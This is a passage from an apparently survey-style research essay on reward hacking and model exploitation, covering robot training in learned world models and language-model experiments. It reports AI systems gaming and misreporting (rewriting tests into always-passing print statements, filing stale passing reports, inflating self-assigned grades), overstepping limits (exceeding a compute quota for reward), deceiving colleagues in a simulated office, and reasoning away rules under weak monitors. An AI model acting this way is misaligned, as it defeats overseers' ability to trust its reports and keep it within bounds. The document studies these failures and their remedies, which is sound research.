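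The theorem still applies if designers consider only good policies, because it covers the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best. It also covers policies that hardly randomise. The matching theorem about reward functions, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proved first, follows as a special case.

The two problems differ when the agent has only a finite list of policies. For any true reward function, there is then a stand-in that treats some unequal policies as equal but never reverses the order of a pair. The later paper adds a condition that the original proof had missed, which rules out a degenerate case. Nobody has found a comparable guarantee for transition models, and a counterexample shows that the same conditions aren't enough.

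#### Turning one failure into the other

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Let $F^\pi$ list how often the policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state of the real world, counting later steps for less. Given a reversed pair, define a new reward function

$$\tilde R = F^{\pi'} - F^{\pi},$$

which pays for whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$. In the real world this function must rank $\pi'$ above $\pi$, because the difference between their scores is the squared length of $\tilde R$, which is positive. A bad reward function in the true world has thus produced the same reversal as the bad model.

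The reverse conversion, from a reward hack to an equivalent fault in the world model, is not always possible. Suppose people want a machine to press the first of two buttons, but its reward function rewards pressing the second. The true reward depends only on which button the machine presses, so no mistake about the consequences could make the second button look better under the true reward. A perfect world model would therefore not remove the hack.

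The result doesn't mean that better reward functions would fix model exploitation in practice, because $\tilde R$ is a mathematical construction based on a known failure. The robot with the cloth needs a better forecast of what the cloth will do.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

A weaker guarantee is possible if designers tolerate small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable only if they rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. The guarantee depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Agents commonly multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

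Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's worst error. More exactly, $\delta$ is the largest amount by which the model and the world can disagree about the probability of any outcome of any action. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists if the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

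For $\varepsilon = 1$, an error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. A simpler rule, slightly stricter than necessary, is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Under either rule, planning about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate. With an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps, the formula rules out only reversals larger than about 50 points, and no policy can earn more than 100.

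Short planning horizons also have a drawback, since a robot that plans only 10 steps ahead has no reason to fetch a mop 20 steps away.

The guarantee is also hard to use, because $\delta$ covers every state and action, while the agent's prediction errors measure accuracy only on those it has tried. The Doom model could have been very accurate on random play and still have had a large $\delta$.

### Three remedies

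Robot builders can't measure $\delta$, so they try to limit the damage from unknown errors. They commonly use three methods, often together.

The most direct is to keep collecting real data:

1. Run the current policy in the world and record what happens.
2. Train the world model to predict the recordings.
3. Freeze the model and improve the policy inside it.
4. Run the improved policy in the world, add the new recordings and return to step 2.

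Step 4 matters because the improved policy goes to places the old recordings don't cover. If the policy has learned to rely on a mistake in the model, the new recordings are likely to contain evidence of it.

Another method is to keep imagined runs, or rollouts, short. The algorithm picks a state from the real recordings, imagines a limited number of steps from there, updates the policy and repeats. This helps because each imagined step builds on the one before. If each step had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, about 90% of ten-step rollouts would stay accurate, but only 37% of 100-step rollouts and under 1% of 500-step ones.

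The remaining method lowers the reward wherever the model seems unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, multiply the reward $R$ for a short stretch of imagined video by a factor that depends on a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R.$$

To obtain $H$, they have the world model generate video for actions that a robot has already carried out, then compare it with the real recording on image features, depth, motion and picture quality. A separate network then learns to predict the score from the generated video, so that it can judge imagined actions that have no recording.

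In the coffee example, suppose $H$ is 0.1 for mopping and 0.5 for the unfamiliar wipe. With $\alpha = 0.3$, mopping is worth 7.76 and wiping 7.65, so the robot mops without having to try the wipe. With $\alpha = 0.1$, mopping is worth 7.92 and wiping 8.55, so it wipes. But a large $\alpha$ also discourages the agent from choosing good, unfamiliar plans. MOReL, a method from 2020, is stricter. Whenever the model is too uncertain about a step, the imagined agent enters a state it can never leave.

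A penalty works only if the detector recognises the errors that matter. HaWMPO's detector learned from past mistakes, and the policy trains against its output. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector failed when a policy trained against it, although it had performed well on examples it hadn't seen.

### Robots trained in generated video

Researchers now use these methods to train robots. The policies are usually vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models first learn to imitate human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can then improve them, but practice on a real robot is slow and can break things, so researchers train the policy in a world model that generates video of what each movement would do.

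*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined fresh data with rollouts that start near the moments where the policy tends to fail. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several cameras and longer tasks. Chen and colleagues added the hallucination penalty. *DexWAC* (2026) tested reinforcement learning in imagination on tasks that need a dexterous robot hand. LIBERO, in the table below, is a standard set of tasks in an ordinary, hand-written simulator that stands in for the real world. WMPO is an earlier method that trains in generated video without special protection against errors in the video.

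| Study | Tasks | Success before | Success after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | LIBERO, 40 tasks, one demonstration each | 40.5% | 69.5% | 50.9% with WMPO |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three tasks on a Franka arm | 51.1% | 80.0% | 64.5% with WMPO |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three tasks on a less precise Piper arm | 15.5% | 28.9% | 18.9% with WMPO |
| Chen and colleagues | LIBERO, three of the four groups of tasks | 48.7% | 63.7% | 60.9% with WoVR, without fresh data |
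| Chen and colleagues | Two tasks on a G1 robot | 67.5% | 80.0% | 72.5% with WoVR |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six tasks on real arms | 39.2% | 55.8% | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Packing a phone in a box | 30% | 75% | 50% with a simplified form of WoVR's rollouts |
| *DexWAC* | Several dexterous-hand tasks | 65.5% | 67.75% | None |

Some of these differences are based on few trials. On the G1 robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 attempts. Chen and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each group of LIBERO tasks after seeing how each setting performed, which probably inflates their result a little.

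#### What fresh data adds

Jiang and colleagues gave each method in the LIBERO comparison the same 2,500 simulator attempts per group of tasks. Reinforcement learning directly on these attempts, without a world model, reached only 44.6%. WoVR used 1,500 attempts to record the original policy, trained that policy inside its world model, and then used the other 1,000 to record the improved policy.

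A control version tested whether the second batch helped because it was new or only because it added more data. It used 2,500 recordings, all from the original policy, and reached 77.5% on two groups of tasks, compared with 82.5% for the version with a fresh batch. Going from 1,500 to 2,500 old recordings had added just 1.7 points. Recordings of the policy's current behavior therefore helped more than additional recordings of its earlier behavior.

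The training curves show a gap like the Doom agent's. Before the fresh batch arrived, success in the imagined tasks could keep rising while success in the simulator lagged. The two curves moved closer together after the researchers retrained the world model. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that tethering corrects model exploitation, and it suggests that the correction has to continue as the policy changes.

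Direct practice still works better than training in a world model when the number of attempts is unlimited. Zhou and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to press a bell from random starting positions. Training in the world model raised its success rate from 73% to 94%. Direct reinforcement learning reached 79% with the same number of real attempts, and 99% when the researchers let it continue until it stopped improving.

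#### What short rollouts add

Starting rollouts near critical moments had a smaller effect in WoVR. Without it, average success on the same two groups of tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

The reason for short rollouts is easier to see in the phone-packing task, which has four stages and takes about 700 steps. When Zhou and colleagues had the world model imagine the whole task from the start, objects drifted or disappeared, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. When they started the model from a real recording at the beginning of each stage, its estimates stayed close to what the robot achieved.

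But short rollouts could also make the policy worse, even when the imagined experience was accurate, if too little of it covered the hardest part of the task. One version divided its practice among the stages in proportion to how often the robot normally reached them, so the last stage got little. That version packed the phone in 20% of trials, down from 30% before the practice. Equal practice on every stage gave 75%.

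#### The price of choosing the best

In DexWAC, the world model learned from only 50 recorded attempts per task, and the paper reports that training may increasingly favour imagined outcomes that are physically impossible. The problem was worst when the system generated several possible actions and chose the one with the highest predicted value.

This happens because the search selects for error as well as for quality. Suppose all the proposals are equally good, and the model's error for each is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model's estimate for a single proposal is right on average, but the highest estimate out of 10 is too high by about $1.5\sigma$ on average, and the highest out of 100 by about $2.5\sigma$. A better search therefore makes an unreliable model more dangerous. LeCun's proposed architecture, which searches for the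 actions with the lowest predicted cost, would face the same difficulty.

This is also why a world model that evaluates policies well may be a poor place to train them. A policy that has never trained in the model has had no chance to adapt to its mistakes. Before using their model for training, Zhou and colleagues compared its success rates with the real robot's on six task-policy pairs and found a correlation of 0.97. In the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that a learned simulator may rank policies usefully and still be unsafe for optimising them if a policy can exploit it.

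### Models that learned mostly from success

A world model can become too optimistic even if reward plays no part in its training rule. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, point out that most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so models trained on them predict poorly when a grasp is badly aligned or the object slips.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations from one group of LIBERO tasks, altered the actions, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and carried out each altered sequence to see whether it failed. A world model that had trained further on the usual data gave a high value to 80% of the sequences that failed. Given one successful and one failed sequence, it ranked the successful one higher about half the time, about as often as chance.

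Training on the altered sequences, with their observed outcomes, cut the 80% to 30%, and the model then ranked success above failure 74% of the time. Part of the change was a general shift toward predicting failure, since the share of successful sequences marked as failures also rose, from 31% to 38%. Three other training runs reduced the 80% by less, so the average over all four runs was 38% rather than 30%. On a real robot arm, the retrained model predicted an outcome closer to success than to failure for 10 of 30 failing sequences, compared with 27 of 30 for a model that had trained further on successes alone.

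Xu and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of the robot's own failures, and it separated successful actions from failing ones much less clearly. The average gap between its values for the two was 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the model trained with altered demonstrations. An altered demonstration begins exactly like a successful one, so the difference in outcome has to come from the difference in action, whereas an ordinary failure may differ from the successes in many other ways.

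These results show a gap in the definition of tethering. The models learned by predicting accurate observations, but people had chosen most of the recordings because the robot succeeded in them, so success still influenced the models' beliefs. A tethered model also needs evidence about actions that fail, which someone has to collect deliberately.

Better predictions don't necessarily improve a robot's performance. In Xu and colleagues' LIBERO tests, the policy succeeded in 96.8% of attempts with ordinary further training and 96.6% with the altered sequences. The policy had little room to improve on LIBERO, but in another simulator some versions of the training made the robot noticeably worse at opening drawers.

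A more faithful world model has improved policies in robotics. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares policies trained with two world models under the same budget, on four real-robot tasks. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher for policies trained with WorldSync, the paper's own model, than for those trained with an existing one. With 25 trials per task, that is three to six extra successes on each.

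Prediction error can also protect a robot while it works. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), a robot uses its recent prediction errors to adjust its estimate of how close it is to an unsafe state, and switches to a cautious backup policy sooner when the model has been unreliable. In simulations with ordinary model errors, this approach had the fewest failures of the methods compared, with a similar success rate. When conditions differed further from what the model had learned, it also had the highest success rate. The robot can respond before the model is retrained, but only if its observations reveal the error.

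### Honest cameras and correct rewards

Nearly all these experiments assume that the cameras show what happened and that the reward measures what people want. In WoVR, the reward comes from a classifier that assigns a point to each imagined image if it estimates the probability of success to be at least 50%. New recordings correct the world model's forecasts of what the camera will show, but correcting the classifier would also require someone to label new images.

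Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, show how such judges fail. In their experiments, reward trains the video model itself, which tethering forbids. The model generates a video of a robot carrying out an instruction, a learned judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring videos more likely. With two general-purpose judges, scores hardly improved, and some videos scored well without showing the task done. In some of these, blur or shadow hid defects, or the robot barely moved. Others had an emptied background or showed physically impossible events. One video with an obstructed view received 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

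Their replacement judge first describes what is visible without seeing the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what it was told to expect. It then checks a fixed list of the task's requirements against the video. The judge gives scores for task completion $T$, physical plausibility $P$ and visual quality $V$, and combines them as

$$(0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

This formula would still give 0.3 to a beautiful, plausible video of a robot failing the task, so a further rule sets the reward to zero when the evidence shows failure or the video hides something essential. The new judge gave fewer undeserved rewards, but it can only check a video against the instruction and general knowledge of how objects behave, not against what would have happened if a robot had acted.

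None of the robot studies gave a policy a realistic chance to gain by making its real camera's view misleading, and their final tests counted completed tasks, not scores from the learned judge. The studies therefore provide good evidence about tying a world model to sensory feedback when that feedback is accurate, but almost none about wireheading. If a policy learned to mislead the camera as the simulated claw did, new recordings would only make the world model better at predicting the misleading view.

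## Controlled experiments with language models

The robots in the last section had cameras that they couldn't easily fool. A language model's input is less closely tied to the world, because much of it is text the model wrote itself. In some set-ups the model also writes the grade, test or report that determines its reward. Researchers have run experiments on each of these arrangements, mostly with small models, and have often deliberately given the models a way to cheat.

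### When a model's own words count as evidence

In *Shaking the Foundations*, Ortega and colleagues (2021) describe a mistake they call an auto-suggestive delusion. A model that learned by predicting an expert's recorded behaviour starts acting on its own, and treats its own actions as if the expert had chosen them, and so as evidence about what the expert knew.

For an invented example, take an office robot that learned from recordings of a human cleaner. The cleaner always knew which of two rooms had a spill and went there first 90% of the time. The robot now works alone, doesn't know where the spill is, and happens to go left. Let $\theta$ be the location of the spill, $a$ the robot's move and $o$ what it sees next. A robot with the delusion calculates

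$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The middle factor is the mistake. It made sense for the cleaner's moves, which depended on the spill, but the robot's move depended on nothing of the kind. The correct calculation leaves it out:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the robot set itself. With the mistake, the robot is 90% sure of the left room before it has seen anything. If a glimpse through a doorway, which is right four times in five, then suggests that the spill is on the right, the deluded robot still gives the left room 69%. The correct figure is 20%.

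Reward plays no part in this. The robot learned only by predicting accurate recordings, so its training satisfied the tethering proposal. Its beliefs didn't stop matching the world until it began to act. Ortega and colleagues show that training can teach a model to leave the factor out, if an expert provides the action the expert would have taken in the situations the model gets into.

*Seeing the Edit* (2026) found a similar effect in two versions of a detector that looks at a photo, writes out its reasoning and then says whether the photo has been edited. The second version had further reinforcement learning. For each of 3,900 images, the study replaced the detector's reasoning with text that the same detector had written about a different photo. When that text was about an authentic photo, both versions called every image authentic. When it was about an edited photo, the first version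 called every image edited, and the second did so for 91.0% of the edited images and 87.8% of the authentic ones. After the swap, the detectors scored between 50.6 and 55.0 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100.

The image therefore had almost no influence on the verdict once the reasoning was written. It may still have shaped the reasoning, since the swap didn't measure how closely a detector attends to the image while writing. But a detector of this kind never checks its verdict against the image, and a reward for correct verdicts would be the same whether the reasoning came from the image or from a lucky guess.

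Another experiment gave multimodal models an image and a false written statement that the image contradicted. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) labels 3,000 of the resulting reasoning traces, from ten models, by whether the model corrected the statement, used the true fact without comment or built on the false one. Some models settled on the wrong answer in their reasoning but then gave the right one, typically by restarting the task after the reasoning and answering from the image. Going back to the image worked better than continuing from the text, but only 34.0% of the traces stated an explicit answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

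### Models that grade their own answers

A model's statements about its own work become more dangerous when they also determine its reward. Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In one condition, the model only answered, and an outside score set the reward. In the other two, which shared the same prompt, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1. These two differed only in whether the reward was the outside score or the model's own grade.

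| Who grades | What sets the reward | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scorer only | Outside score | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Model and outside scorer | Outside score | Grades about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Model and outside scorer | The model's own grade | Grades about 0.92 above accuracy, which stayed at about 0.05 |

The link between grade and reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. The remaining 0.55 looks like ordinary overconfidence, but part of it may come from the outside score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words would score badly. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, grades that didn't affect reward were about right or slightly too low.

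Llama inflated its grades and mostly stopped doing the tasks, while Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

Tampering was very easy in Africa and Ting's experiment because the reward was a number that the model typed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would find a less obvious way to tamper. It also doesn't show what the models believed about their summaries. Once a high grade earns reward, a model has a reason to write one regardless of the summary's quality, so the grade no longer shows what the model would have said without the reward. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't set its reward, to influence whether people deploy it.

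#### Training on agreement

A less obvious loop rewards a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers each question many times and earns a point for every answer that matches the most common one, so nobody needs to know the right answers.

A hypothetical example shows why training a model towards its own most common answers can work at first. On 70 of 100 maths questions, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Its accuracy starts at 54%. If training goes on long enough, the model always answers the 70 correctly, which raises its accuracy to 70% without any outside information. But it also always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 30, and further voting can't correct those errors.

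A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn full reward much more easily by giving one answer to every question than by answering correctly, but its accuracy would then be close to zero. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) found that training on self-agreement in mathematics quickly came close to training on the correct answers, but the reward then began to favour answers that were confident and wrong. Rewarding a model's confidence has the same weakness, since confidence can rise without the answers improving.

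Scoring against outside answers removes the incentive to agree on a falsehood. In Africa and Ting's experiment, reward and accuracy never diverged when the outside score set the reward. This protection lasts only as long as the model can't access whatever produces that score.

### Reported scores and real work

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 4 and 3 billion parameters, to solve medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also influence their own scores because they had permission to rewrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody suggested that they should.

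Both models went through the same three phases, in each of five repeated runs:

1. For about ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed to profit. Their new tests still checked the answers, and their own programs couldn't pass them.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They went back to rewriting the tests, and now replaced the checks with print statements that couldn't fail. This soon dominated the training.

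Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because honest solutions earned so little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, the larger model kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase, though the smaller one did. They also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training update, and both models went back to cheating sooner when the limit was lower.

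They then looked for signs of cheating in the models' internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences, unrelated to programming, that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference in activity between them to define a direction. Activity along this direction separated cheating attempts from the rest with a score of 97, where 50 is chance. To reduce cheating, they gave less training credit to attempts with high activity along the direction. They report that this suppressed cheating more reliably than blocking the direction while the model writes.

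Reinforcement learning left the direction almost unchanged, which suggests that it is a stable measure. However, Wu and Tang found this in models whose reward didn't depend on the direction. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector also worked well until an agent trained against it. Wu and Tang acknowledge that when a model can edit its tests, the simplest remedy is to remove its write permission.

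#### A false report and a broken rule

Protecting the measurement doesn't prevent every harmful way of raising a score. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) uses the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B to compare two kinds of task that differ in whether such protection prevents the harm.

In the repair task, the agent fixes faulty software and publishes a report that it works, and the reward is based on that report. The agent is supposed to test the current version, but it can also use its tools to change the checks or submit an old report that shows a pass. In the computing task, the agent completes jobs with its own computer and with requests to an outside service, which are allowed up to a set limit. Requests beyond this limit break the rule but do complete more jobs, and the reward counts completed jobs correctly.

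Shen ran each task under a strict rule and under a looser one, and checked the real work separately from the reward. Each figure below comes from 48 attempts.

| Task and training | Real work under the loose rule (maximum 1) | Attempts that broke the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, before training | 0.926 | 2% |
| Repair, trained on task reward | 0.208 | 100% |
| Repair, with a penalty for violations | 0.813 | 0% |
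| Computing, before training | 0.834 | 27% |
| Computing, trained on task reward | 0.999 | 75% |
| Computing, with a penalty for violations | 0.965 | 8% |

The reported score on the repair task approached its maximum while the real repairs mostly stopped. This is measurement tampering, and a reward that depended on the state of the software would have exposed it. On the computing task, the extra work was real, so better measurement would not have helped, and an engineer who looked only at finished jobs would have seen a model getting better.

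The penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule at any point. If $V_s$ is the highest reward available to a rule-breaker and $V_c$ the highest available to an agent that complies, the best policy complies exactly when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c.$$

The penalty worked well when applied from the start of training, but it was less effective on a model that had already learned the shortcut. On the computing task, that model still broke the strict rule in 34 of 48 attempts after training with the penalty, compared with 44 when training continued without it. The check behind the penalty also had access to everything the agent did, which few real monitors have.

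Shen deliberately included only tasks that the agent could complete honestly but where some violation earned more reward than every honest strategy. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary training contains such conflicts, but they suggest that a few may be enough to teach a model to break rules. When only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, the model still committed a violation that increased its reward in 47 of 48 attempts at the computing task after 128 updates. Training also introduced new violations. On nine cases where the original model never broke the rule in 36 attempts, the trained model broke it in 32.

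The instructions stated the rules every time, so missing information is a poor explanation for these violations. The models' reasoning is important here because the experiments didn't record what the models concluded about the rules as they broke them.

### Reasoning shaped by rewards for actions

Most current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they act. The reasoning serves as a workspace for beliefs, but it is also output, and the training that shapes the model's actions also adjusts the network that writes the reasoning. Reward can therefore influence the reasoning even when the reasoning itself is not graded.

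Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that it doesn't. The analysis concerns an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and pays a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule pays better on average, training can favour an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle and not as evidence of what its designers want. A similar argument applies to the reasoning. Let the agent write reasoning $z$ and then take action $a$, with a reward $R(a)$ that ignores $z$. The reasoning still has an expected reward,

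$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid z] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid z)\,R(a),$$

because it changes which action follows. Reinforcement learning makes a line of reasoning more likely when this figure is above average.

The following numbers are invented. An agent that obeys the rule completes its mission 40% of the time, and an agent that breaks it completes the mission every time. The agent earns 1 point for success and loses 2 for getting caught. It breaks the rule 10% of the time when it takes the rule seriously in its reasoning, and 90% of the time when it argues that the rule doesn't apply today.

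| Chance that the monitor catches a violation | Expected reward for a violation | After taking the rule seriously | After explaining it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

With the weaker monitor, training favours the excuse even though nobody grades the excuse itself. The better monitor reverses this, but only while it catches more than 30% of violations. Baum warns that further training can make the agent less safe by teaching it to evade the monitor.

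However, the calculation does not show why training would favour self-deception in particular. A model that openly decided to break the rule would get the same reward as one that made an excuse, provided both took the same actions. Training would favour self-deception if something else made the open decision less likely to lead to those actions. Earlier safety training might do this by making the model stop whenever it has written that an action is forbidden, and so might a monitor that reads the reasoning.

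Experiments with trained models fit the general argument. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied models that were given instructions conflicting with behaviour they had already learned through reinforcement learning, and found motivated reasoning in favour of what training had rewarded. Motivated reasoning can also spread without further reward. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, began with a 9-billion-parameter model deliberately trained to prefer gambles, which sometimes rationalised its choices. New models trained to imitate its reasoning and answers also became motivated reasoners. This happened with three model families, and even when the examples came from dilemmas in which no choice broke a rule.

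Motivated reasoning may also have sources other than reward. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) induced identity-driven reasoning in eight models just by assigning them personas. Prompts designed to reduce the bias had little effect. Human writing contains plenty of motivated reasoning, and a model that predicts human writing well will have learned to produce it.

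#### What the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can omit the real reason for its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured one option. Models sometimes switched to that option and wrote a justification that never mentioned the hint. Classifiers using the models' internal activity could identify such cases.

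*Do models say what they learn?*, which describes itself as incomplete work, reports a related failure after training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to give a 7-billion-parameter model a simple bias in loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. According to the paper, the model came to decide entirely by the chosen attribute but rarely named it as a reason. A motive stated in a model's reasoning is informative, but a motive may also be present when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

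### From "false" to "not a lie"

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) looked for motivated reasoning in an everyday task with no explicit reward. Four employees of a simulated company each have a personal AI agent, and the agents settle who works on what. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told colleagues in private messages that they avoid working with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of the two has to work with him. The agents can read these messages but are instructed not to reveal or hint at private matters. Another agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for concrete reasons.

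Alice's agent therefore can't get her the other assignment, keep her secret and give an honest explanation all at once. It could still be honest by declining to explain or by accepting the work with Bob. Alice is also badly prepared for the assignment that would keep her away from Bob, and her agent can read a message in which she says so.

Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each and studied the two competing agents in every run, 140 agents in total. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of the 135 gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed that their employee suited the other assignment better. Others said something true that wasn't their real reason. Most runs ended without a valid plan because neither agent gave way. Disclosure of the secret fell as confidentiality instructions got stronger, from 71% with no instruction to 1% with the strongest.

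In their reasoning, agents frequently acknowledged the evidence against their own claims and then concluded that the claims weren't false. This is the clearest example here of an agent's beliefs shifting to suit its goal. The agents had read the relevant messages but drew the wrong conclusion from them, so better access to the facts wouldn't have helped. Nothing in the simulated office ever contradicted that conclusion, so a world model that learned from prediction errors would have had no error to learn from.

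Taraz and colleagues deliberately created the conflict and ruled out easier ways to resolve it, for example by removing another employee who could have taken Alice's place. A language model judged which statements were deceptive. The two agents in each run influenced each other, so the 140 cases aren't independent. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show where the habit came from.

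### The sentence that stopped the cheating

In an experiment from October 2026, changing only coding agents' instructions stopped them from cheating. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the agents 20 short Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so no program could follow the specification and pass every test. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

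The instructions told the agent to follow the specification, said that the team would accept the task when all tests passed, and forbade changes to the test file. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or if its program passed the false test. Two of the seven models never cheated, and the other five cheated in 88% of the runs that match the later comparison.

Ozer and Nti then added a passage that begins "If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes priority". The agent never cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 of them it left the false test failing and reported the conflict. Telling the agent in the prompt that it had repeatedly failed and faced criticism for it made no difference.

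The result is striking, but the passage did more than rank two instructions. It also told the agent not to fit its code to the test, to leave the test failing and to explain the problem, and it added that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. The experiment can't separate the effects of naming the cheat, forbidding it and offering an acceptable alternative. Ozer and Nti added the condition after seeing their main results, following a colleague's comments, and they present it as exploratory.

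A warning about surveillance did much less than the new passage. Ozer and Nti planned in advance to test a note saying that a human auditor would review every file change. The note appeared to lower the odds of cheating, but the effect wasn't significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. In two models, it made cheating agents more likely to consider detection in their reasoning (from 18% to 53% in one and 17% to 62% in the other), but neither model cheated significantly less.

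This is not evidence about training, because Ozer and Nti used finished models, and nobody outside the companies that made them knows which rewards shaped them. *Steering RL Training*, a project that studies how to prevent reward hacking, excludes this kind of behaviour because it may be closer to ordinary cheating or to confusion about instructions.

### Errors of belief or of priority

Ozer and Nti's records indicate that most of the agents that cheated understood their situation. Two language models reviewed the reasoning from all 467 runs with cheating, including those outside the comparison above. Both classified the agent as having recognised the conflict between test and specification in 454 of them, or 97%. In 161, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. These agents had accurate beliefs about the code, and an agent whose world model had no errors about Python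 would have cheated just as readily.

The agents may still have been wrong about what their users wanted. One agent reasoned, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." That could be an excuse or an honest guess about an ambiguous instruction. The clarifying passage doesn't show which, because it both informs the agent and gives it an order. A better experiment would be to tell the agent that the user cares more about the specification, without telling it what to do. If the agent then stopped cheating, its earlier cheating would have been at least partly due to a false belief about the user.

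An experiment on business decisions separates the two more clearly. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) compares how eight models handled a safety risk with and without a mandate to pursue profit. The models acknowledged the risk in over 99% of runs in every condition, but the mandate changed how they responded to it. Reasoning that used profit to dismiss the concern rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, while reasoning that used profit to support raising the alarm fell from 56.0% to 46.1%. The share of runs in which a model admitted the risk, dismissed it on financial grounds and let the plan proceed rose from 6.4% to 11.9%. Such runs remained a minority, but ignorance of the risk can't explain the increase.

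Another approach changes what a model believes about its grader and tests whether its behaviour changes to match. OpenAI defines reward-seeking this way because a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them. In one of its examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but stray text next to the request indicates that the grader rewards even ones. The model understands the request, but reasons that it should output an even number to satisfy the grader, and answers 4.

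The full method uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader favors and what some other authority favors, such as its users or the law. Researchers do this with versions of the model saved at different points in reinforcement learning and compare whom each version tries to please. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no sign that the training made it aim at its grader. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers therefore doesn't always produce a model that aims at its grader, and why models differ is unknown.

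Seeing others cheat successfully can also affect whether an agent cheats. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments by Sumer Vaid, with 20,111 agents from six models. After viewing an accepted cheating solution, 94% of coding agents copied one. An accepted solution is evidence of what passes, so the agents may have reasonably concluded that such solutions were acceptable in that setting. But the behaviour reportedly persisted after rejection, which would be unexpected if the agents had simply misunderstood the standards.

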